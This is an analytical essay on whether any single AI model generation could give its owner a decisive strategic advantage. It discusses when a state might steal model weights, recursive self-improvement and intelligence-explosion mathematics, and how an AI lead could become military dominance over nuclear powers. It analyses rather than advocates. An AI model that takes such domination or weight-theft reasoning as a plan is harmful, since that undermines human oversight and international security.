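# Whether any single AI model generation will be strategically decisive

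## What it would mean for one AI model to be decisive

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release a better model within months of the last one. Some analysts expect a single generation of models, most likely the first that can carry out AI research without people, to give its owner a permanent advantage over rivals. Others expect steady progress in which rivals soon match every model. The disagreement matters for defence as well as business, because a state that could steal a model would have to decide which one to steal.

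A thief would steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training. But the weights reveal little of the developer's algorithmic secrets, its unpublished knowledge of how to train and improve models. The thief therefore gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, and only a little of the ability to make the next one.

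*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which China must choose when to steal an American company's AI model. The company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-1 that makes its algorithmic research 50% faster, and China's best developer is about six months behind. In mid-2026 Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, "but perhaps only once", since the company would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders consider whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a more advanced model, at the risk that OpenBrain's security improves beyond their reach. They wait, and in February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Russia tries at about the same time and fails, in part because "they waited too long". By August China has Agent-2 running and has trained it further, but it is still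 two months behind and progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of computing power.

*AI 2027* is a story, not evidence of what a real state would do, but it lays out the options well. A state with access can steal today's best model, wait for a better one and risk losing the chance, or steal repeatedly. *AI 2027* mostly rules out the last option by supposing that one theft prevents another. Waiting makes sense only if some coming model is worth much more than the ones before it.

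### Leads and decisive advantage

A lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. Test scores are hard to convert into months because a single test often cannot separate models of very different ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, a gap of 0.14 units is a lead of about three months. On this measure, the leading laboratories were within a year of each other, and probably within a few months.

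A lead of that size is commercially useful, but "decisive" means something far stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a degree of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination", wording that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) adopt in *Against racing to AGI*. The definition concerns only ability, so a state could have such an advantage and never use it. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient for dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

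Being much stronger than everyone else is also not enough. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States was more powerful by every measure and still failed to get the government it wanted. Even the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 may not have been decisive. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have used the monopoly to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

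### Three claims that people run together

The case for a decisive model usually mixes three claims. The jump claim is that capability will leap between two generations. The threshold claim is that capability will rise steadily but pass a point at which its effects change sharply. The compounding claim is that a lead will produce further gains until rivals cannot catch up. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

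AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above what past progress would predict, and expresses its size in years of earlier progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) The group's example is computer chess, where the ratings of the best programs rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at once. Very little followed, because a better chess program does not help its owner write the next one. The jump also crossed no threshold that mattered outside chess, since computers had already beaten a world champion ten years before. A trend can be extremely fast without containing a discontinuity.

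A more recent but messier candidate, this one from AI, is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose risk assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), is dated April 7. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests of cyberattack skill and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to that evaluation on April 30 and noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. The jump was therefore about seven months, but the visible lead lasted 23 days. Publication dates are a rough guide, since a company has its model for some time before announcing it, but this is clearly a jump without a compounding lead.

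Mythos Preview may not have been a jump. *How good is Mythos* points to CyberGym, a test on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, almost exactly on the trend line. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models substantially exceeded that pace, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves open whether a new, faster trend has begun. *Over eight months of progress in two* also raises the possibility of a faster trend in Anthropic's general capability progress. Only results from later models can show whether a point above the old trend line is a one-off or the start of a steeper one. Abilities absent in one generation do appear in the next, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether they arrive suddenly or only seem to because of how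 people test for them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fits the existing trend, given its size and the time elapsed, but that its cyber skills have crossed the threshold at which they become frightening. He adds that the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively a trend break of its own. A small, expected gain in skill can matter a great deal if it is the gain that makes an attack succeed.

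The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a strategic version of the threshold in Grace's discussion. Suppose that AI research capacity goes from a small part of what the world values to most of it. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then find itself with 90%, without having improved abruptly, because what it already holds would be worth more. Christiano thought this would matter only if it happened fast and took people by surprise, and he rated it as not too likely. AI Impacts is sceptical for another reason. If a new ability transformed the economy, some older and broader measure, such as how well people turn resources into profit, should jump as well. That seems right, but the jump would then be in the model's effects rather than in the model itself, so a thief watching only test scores would still have no warning.

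The remaining possibility is that a lead compounds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes supporters' view that once AI systems do most AI research, the gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small head start becomes insurmountable. It cites an Anthropic pitch deck which predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In spring 2026 no developer looks that far ahead, at least in cyber skills, though the later cycles are still to come. Supporters usually say that compounding begins once AI research is automated, but it could also happen without such a threshold. A developer with more chips than its rival can pull away even if progress is smooth, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain stays ahead of China even though China has a copy of OpenBrain's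 model.

But a gap can grow without becoming harder to close, and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, once missed this. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputed the view that such an advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. As Kokotajlo later restated the argument, a thirty-year technological lead was plausibly enough for dominance during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, the argument goes, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are reasonably common.

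In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that the mistake was to suppose that the lead would last. If every project keeps its ideas private and finds new ones in proportion to those it already has, each stock of ideas might double every year. A leader with 100 ideas and a follower with 50 would then have 800 and 400 after three years. The gap in ideas would have grown eightfold, but the follower would still be exactly one year behind. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp three seconds apart, which stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows. If most new ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks because both projects benefit from general progress.

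So "the gap can only grow" may be true if the gap is measured in ideas but false if it is measured in months. A reader suggested to Kokotajlo that the power to dominate might depend on the gap in ideas, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". Much of the compounding claim depends on whether the reader's suggestion is right.

The claims also affect when a thief would want to act. A thief who expects a jump or a threshold has a reason to wait until a model past that point exists, while one who expects leads to compound has a reason to hurry, because a delay now becomes a larger gap later.

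### Whether a generation is a real unit

A model generation is a major new version of a developer's best model, as distinct from small updates to the same model, but people use the word loosely. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) treats GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 as four generations and reports average scores of 63.9%, 80.7%, 84.9% and 87.2% on a fixed set of business questions. Going by the names, GPT-4.1 was a minor update and GPT-5 a major one. Yet GPT-4.1 scored nearly 17 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-5 scored only about 4 points higher than GPT-4.1, although gains do get harder to see as scores approach the top of a test.

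Product names can also mislead. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. "Mythos" can refer to more than one model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* is about a newer model than the one Anthropic assessed in April.

The idea of a model generation has some basis, because from time to time a developer trains a new model with far more computation than the last. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-1 gets about 200 times as much as GPT-4 had. But the developer keeps improving the model afterward, and they call "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer by that point. Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and twice as fast by the following January, under the same name, and OpenBrain updates the weights of Agent-2 every day. What a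 thief would get therefore depends on when they steal the weights as much as on which model they steal.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* runs into the same difficulty from another side. The proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), is a test for whether AI progress has sped up dangerously: a company crosses the threshold when its models improve at five times a baseline rate or more, over at least three months. If new models come out more often than that, no single step from one model to the next can ever qualify. The remedy is to measure across several models:

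$$r_{n,k} = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}$$

Here $C_n$ is the capability of the newest model, $t_n$ is its date, and $k$ is the number of models one has to count back to cover three months. It makes no difference whether those three months contain one new model or five. This suggests reading "one generation will be decisive" as a claim about a short period of progress, however many releases it includes.

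### Decisive against whom

That stretch of progress also has to be decisive against a particular rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number successive capability levels CL-1, CL-2 and so on. A country with very advanced AI could dominate a rival that has only today's AI without being able to dominate one that is a single level behind. They suggest that dominance might take CL-30 against CL-15. People who want their country to race for advanced AI seem to imagine some level N at which it would dominate every rival below that level, including one at N−1.

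The claim that a lead of many levels would be decisive is easily confused with the claim that a lead of one level would be. It is fairly plausible that superhuman AI would defeat a present-day army, but by the time such AI exists, the main rival will have better AI than it has today. If only a gap of fifteen levels is decisive, then no single generation is. A state that steals a model every few levels, and can run and improve it, never falls far enough behind to lose, so it has little reason to wait for any particular model. If level N does beat level N−1, however, stealing the wrong model could be as bad as stealing none.

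The faster AI progresses, the more capability levels a lead of a given length contains. In *AI 2027*, American officials ask in August 2027 whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". At today's pace, six months is perhaps one generation. But by June 2027 in the scenario, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic research ten times as fast, so six months brings about five years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If AI systems can speed up AI research to anything like that degree, a rival only months behind could be many levels behind in capability.

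## How automated AI research could set one model generation apart

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Analysts now mostly discuss a narrower version, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving AI software and progress accelerates rapidly without needing more or better chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to build and manufacture. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

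### The feedback loop

The loop starts with a model that can do some of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and judging which results to follow up. The developer runs many copies of it. Their work leads to better training methods, better data and ways of running models with less compute, and the developer uses these to build the next model. If the new model needs less compute, the same chips can run more copies. If it is more capable, each copy gets more done and can take over tasks that people still had to do. Either way, the developer can do more research in the next round.

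The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs meant to match up to a day of human work. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction.

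The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also measures research ability crudely, by the number of researchers. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by this measure, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

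Other technologies have helped improve themselves without setting off explosive progress. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. As models do a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up more of the next round.

### Why progress accelerates when r is above 1

A growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because improvements get harder to find. For example, a developer can remove duplicated text from its training data only once. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

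The returns to research effort, r, measure which of these two forces is stronger. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain r by asking what happens to software when research effort doubles. If the software becomes twice as efficient, r is 1, and if it becomes four times as efficient, r is 2. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of researchers that can run on the same chips. When r is above 1, doubling this workforce more than doubles software efficiency, which more than doubles the workforce again, and each round goes faster than the last. When r is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles efficiency, and progress slows.

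Chan and colleagues derive the threshold from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the software and $E$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ says how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time, and $\beta$ says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, effort is proportional to software quality, so $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. Substituting this and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of software quality, with $c$ standing for the constant $k^{\lambda}$:

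$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, growth accelerates, meaning that the growth rate rises as $A$ rises. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if $\lambda$ is smaller, it falls. Since $r$ is $\lambda/\beta$, growth accelerates only when $r$ is greater than 1.

In a worked example, Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which make r about 1.4. The difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. The ninth takes about two weeks. All nine take 17 months, and by then progress is more than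 ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times today's pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

This is the source of the claim that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The claim holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. It also relies on a high value of $\lambda$. Tadepalli and others who use the same equation cap $\lambda$ at 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and an average of 1.40 is well above that. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. An estimate of r can show whether progress would accelerate, but predicting when requires separate estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which are even less certain.

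Acceleration also increases the advantage of a lead of fixed length. In Kokotajlo's example the leader always had twice as many ideas as the follower, but here the ratio grows. If a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's at the start of the worked example and about fourteen times as good seventeen months later. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists this widening gap among the dangers of automated AI research because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

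### What the estimates of r rest on

Chan and colleagues take their estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, from Ho and Whitfill's study of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and measured results using existing estimates of how quickly the field's software had become more efficient.

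Counts of language research papers leave out relevant work from other fields, such as the computer vision research behind much of the design feature called residual connections, which language models rely on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count, including academic work, would show research effort growing more slowly and so raise r. Chan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction. Computing power grew very fast over the same years, and some methods help only in large models, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from increased computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be lower than the historical figures suggest.

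Ho and Whitfill also estimated r a second way, using OpenAI's staff numbers and its spending on computing power instead of papers. During steady progress, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put efficiency growth at about 1.1 and effort growth, which combines staff and computing power, at about 1.15, so r is slightly below 1.

Tadepalli argues that most of these studies measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They track how cheaply a developer can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how cheaply the developer can run it. Tadepalli's own estimate, which uses mainly data on running costs, is 1.07. The table lists it with other estimates Tadepalli collects, including one from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and one that draws on the history of chess programs.

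| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only the one for language models has a range entirely above 1, so the estimates only weakly support acceleration. When r is near 1, small differences in it lead to very different outcomes, and nobody can yet measure r precisely enough to tell which to expect.

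Even if r is above 1 now, it cannot stay there forever, because software efficiency has physical limits. Forethought assumes that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching those limits. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that much progress would take 6 to 16 years, but in a software intelligence explosion it would happen much faster.

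### Computing power for experiments

None of the figures in the table allows for a shortage of chips. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of AI researchers multiplies while the supply of chips hardly changes. Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for this, based on their estimate that about two thirds of a laboratory's research spending goes on computing power. If that share reflects how much computing power contributes to results, extra researchers can supply only the remaining third, and every estimate of r is divided by three. Even the highest, 1.89, becomes 0.63. The study that produced the tenfold speed-up therefore also contains a calculation in which progress fizzles out.

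The correction assumes that extra researchers always help somewhat, even with no extra chips. Whether they do depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A clever researcher might choose experiments better and need fewer of them, but someone still has to test the idea. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when that happens, the two can probably substitute for each other.

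Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, research can keep growing when only one of them grows, but if it is below 1, the scarcer one limits progress. Their basic calculation gives 2.58, which supports the case for an intelligence explosion. But models also became much larger over the period, and a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. When Whitfill and Wu instead count how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model, the estimate drops to −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

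The data are too limited to show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they applied one ratio to every company in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed, and the lower estimate depends on that number. They acknowledge that this assumption could be badly wrong.

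A bottleneck also might not limit progress straight away. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought uses a standard economic formula in which computing power does hold research back. With one commonly used setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That rules out runaway growth, but it would still fit a year of progress into about twelve days. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, however, the limit is much tighter and there may be hardly any speed-up.

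Experiments may also become more efficient. Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made them so in the past and could continue to. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms improve experiments and training runs equally. If developers use the gains to build larger models, and useful experiments must grow with those models, the developers are no better off.

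Automated researchers could get around a shortage of chips by learning about large models from small ones. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve the method. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports discouraging evidence that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the possibility that developers found that kind of improvement simply because they had ever more chips. If so, the past is a poor guide to what millions of automated researchers could find using only the chips they already had.

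Limited computing power for experiments seems the friction most likely to stop the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes and comparing how much each group discovers. Only a few companies could run that experiment at the scale of the largest models.

### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

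Data is a greater obstacle in some fields than in others. Developers have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead let a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then train it on whether the attempts succeed. This method suits AI research because an AI system can change a training program and quickly see whether the change helps. In biology, checking an answer may require laboratory work, which takes time and money.

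An intelligence explosion could improve some capabilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research for AI progress to accelerate. A developer could therefore end up with a model far ahead of every rival at making AI training more efficient, but only a little ahead at most of what a company or state would use it for. Some of the narrow progress might also improve broad capabilities. For instance, an AI system trying to raise its test scores could stumble on a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every area.

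Research tasks that AI cannot do are a different kind of obstacle. Even if AI did nine tenths of the work instantly, the project would move only as fast as people could do the rest. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone forces the developer to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. An explosion requires each to improve fast enough, regardless of how fast the other improves.

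Tadepalli estimates capability using the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines the time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research that people still do. If people did all the research at first, their share would be 40% after one doubling, 16% after two and 6% after three.

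On these figures, the return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the return for efficiency is 1.07, only just above it. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence and found an explosion in 49% of them. In another 37%, only efficiency fell short. The 49% depends on which ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not a probability, and the calculation leaves out the shortage of experiments. The estimate for capability is also probably too high. It assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but a short task that needs good judgement could easily take longer to automate than a long one that needs only code.

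Training runs take time however clever the researchers are, and at present they can last three months or more. Ord shows why this matters with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed in two years, and that the AI systems designing them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. The speed becomes infinite only because the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a limited number fit into four years, and the speed stays finite however much each round improves it.

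The worked example with r at 1.4 has the same flaw, because it reaches infinity after about 19 months if continued past the ninth doubling. Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth will instead accelerate while AI shortens the loop, settle into a very fast but steady exponential once the loop cannot get any shorter, and eventually level off. Ord does not find this especially reassuring, because even a plain tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

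Developers have ways around long training runs. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten them, and Chan and colleagues note that a developer can keep improving a model after its main training run. But if the runs stay long while research speeds up, each generation will contain more progress than the one before. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run spans two and a half years of ordinary progress, and the next model can use everything researchers learned in that time. Long runs would then slow the explosion but also make the steps between models larger, which the jump claim depends on.

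### How far automation has come

Anthropic publishes the most specific figures. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that the company released only the totals, so outsiders cannot see which tasks make up the 26%. If staff spent all the time they saved on the remaining 74% of the work, and every part of that work was essential, research would go about 35% faster. AI also helps with work it cannot do alone, so the real gain is probably larger.

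Other measures have risen just as steeply. AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, the Claude models of 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Yet GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

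None of these numbers shows whether the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues try to work this out with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. With computing power fixed, raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which suggests that making algorithms 15% more efficient takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

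Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet reached this threshold. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

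An average can hide a recent change, however, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. If the whole fourfold improvement came from the last eight points, each was worth 19%, which is above the threshold, but if the true improvement over those points was only twofold, each was worth 9%. The existing data fit both versions. Chan and colleagues believe newer systems are approaching the threshold, which seems reasonable, but nobody knows how close they are.

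Forecasts of full automation vary widely. In August 2025 METR asked specialists and experienced forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The specialists' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend in METR's time horizon and tentatively project that AI systems will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. The August 2025 answers are old for this field and were given before the jump from 1% to 26% was known.

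### One model or several?

Most of this evidence suggests that the loop builds up over several models. Eth and Davidson stress that their argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capability, only on ordinary software improvements that feed back into research. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June, both during the five months in which its automated share rose to 26%, so the rise cannot be attributed to one model alone. In Tadepalli's calculation, AI never takes over all the research, because each doubling of the time horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work, and the key variable is how quickly the doublings occur.

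Even if r is above 1 and one model completes the automation of research, that model may not look remarkable. In the worked example, progress is only 31% faster after the first doubling, 4.5 months in. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, from models that the first one helped create. A state that stole the first model would have only the starting point and would still need the chips to continue the process.

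AI research may also be automated in stages, over several model generations. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, expects AI to become reliable at a great many tasks without becoming intelligent enough to transform whole fields. A reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely replied at Interconnects by setting out the argument of *AI 2027* in stages. In that argument, developers first build an AI system that can do all the programming in AI research. Without its help, people might then need about five more years to build one that can do the rest of the research too. With its help they would presumably need less time, but there would still be two milestones, quite possibly with several model generations between them.

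Cunningham and colleagues describe another way observers could wrongly think an intelligence explosion has started. AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. If two processes each use half of the computing power, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and any further gains must come from the other. Progress would speed up and then stall, but a rival who saw the speedup might reasonably conclude that the explosion had begun.

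The case for one identifiable model depends on what research work people still do when automation is nearly complete. Tadepalli's smooth decline assumes that the remaining work consists of many separate tasks, which AI takes over gradually as its time horizons lengthen. But if most of that work depends on a single missing ability, such as the "taste" that researchers use to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, AI could do 80% or 90% of the work for some time without transforming the pace of research. The first model with good enough taste would then let AI do nearly all the rest at once. That model would cross a true threshold and be worth much more to its owner than the one before. Anthropic has found that its models increasingly make better research decisions than people do, which suggests that taste is improving gradually, although choosing the next step in a project is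 much easier than choosing the project.

Outsiders might not recognise such a model in time. Companies use new systems in their own research before releasing them. Ord also points out that a finite run of measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens next.

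## How a lead in AI could become power over other states

A model that automates AI research gives its owner better AI. To dominate another state, the owner must still turn that AI into something that works against an army, an economy or a government, and the most important rivals have nuclear weapons. Whether one model generation could be decisive depends on how long that takes and what else the owner needs.

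### Aschenbrenner's claim about months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI well beyond it. Amadori and colleagues quote the main steps of his argument. He expects the stronger AI to bring superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and missile defence with better sensors and targeting. Robot factories could also make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He concludes that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and that the leader could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own.

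In this argument, one developer leads another by months, but building the weapons takes longer. Aschenbrenner expects existing armed forces to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". If the weapons take three years to build, and a rival six months behind builds them just as fast, the leader would be the only state with them for six months. That might be long enough if the weapons are as overwhelming as Aschenbrenner expects, but the leader would have to be willing to attack a nuclear power in that time. The argument is stronger if the lead grows during the three years, and weaker if the rival uses them to prepare.

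Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that a short lead would last. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he notes that China is behind the United States in AI, but not by years. If an American company built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), Chinese developers would probably follow closely. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly on superintelligence, as it did with the atomic bomb.

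### What a nuclear deterrent changes

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon replies to claims like Aschenbrenner's. He means his argument to apply to any AI, up to and including superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before they existed, a small country's safety depended on its allies and the size of its forces. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea stop developing its own.

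Fearon compares great-power wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger, stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. To avoid this bidding, the stronger side would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Better drones or a bigger economy would not be enough.

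### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks are probably the quickest way to use a lead, because a new model can start looking for software flaws as soon as it is running. The attacker also needs a way into critical systems and armed forces ready to exploit the disruption. Fearon expects the loss of an enemy's command systems to be temporary. An attacker who wanted to remove the nuclear threat permanently would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Damage from sabotaging the weapons themselves might take longer to repair, but would probably be temporary too.

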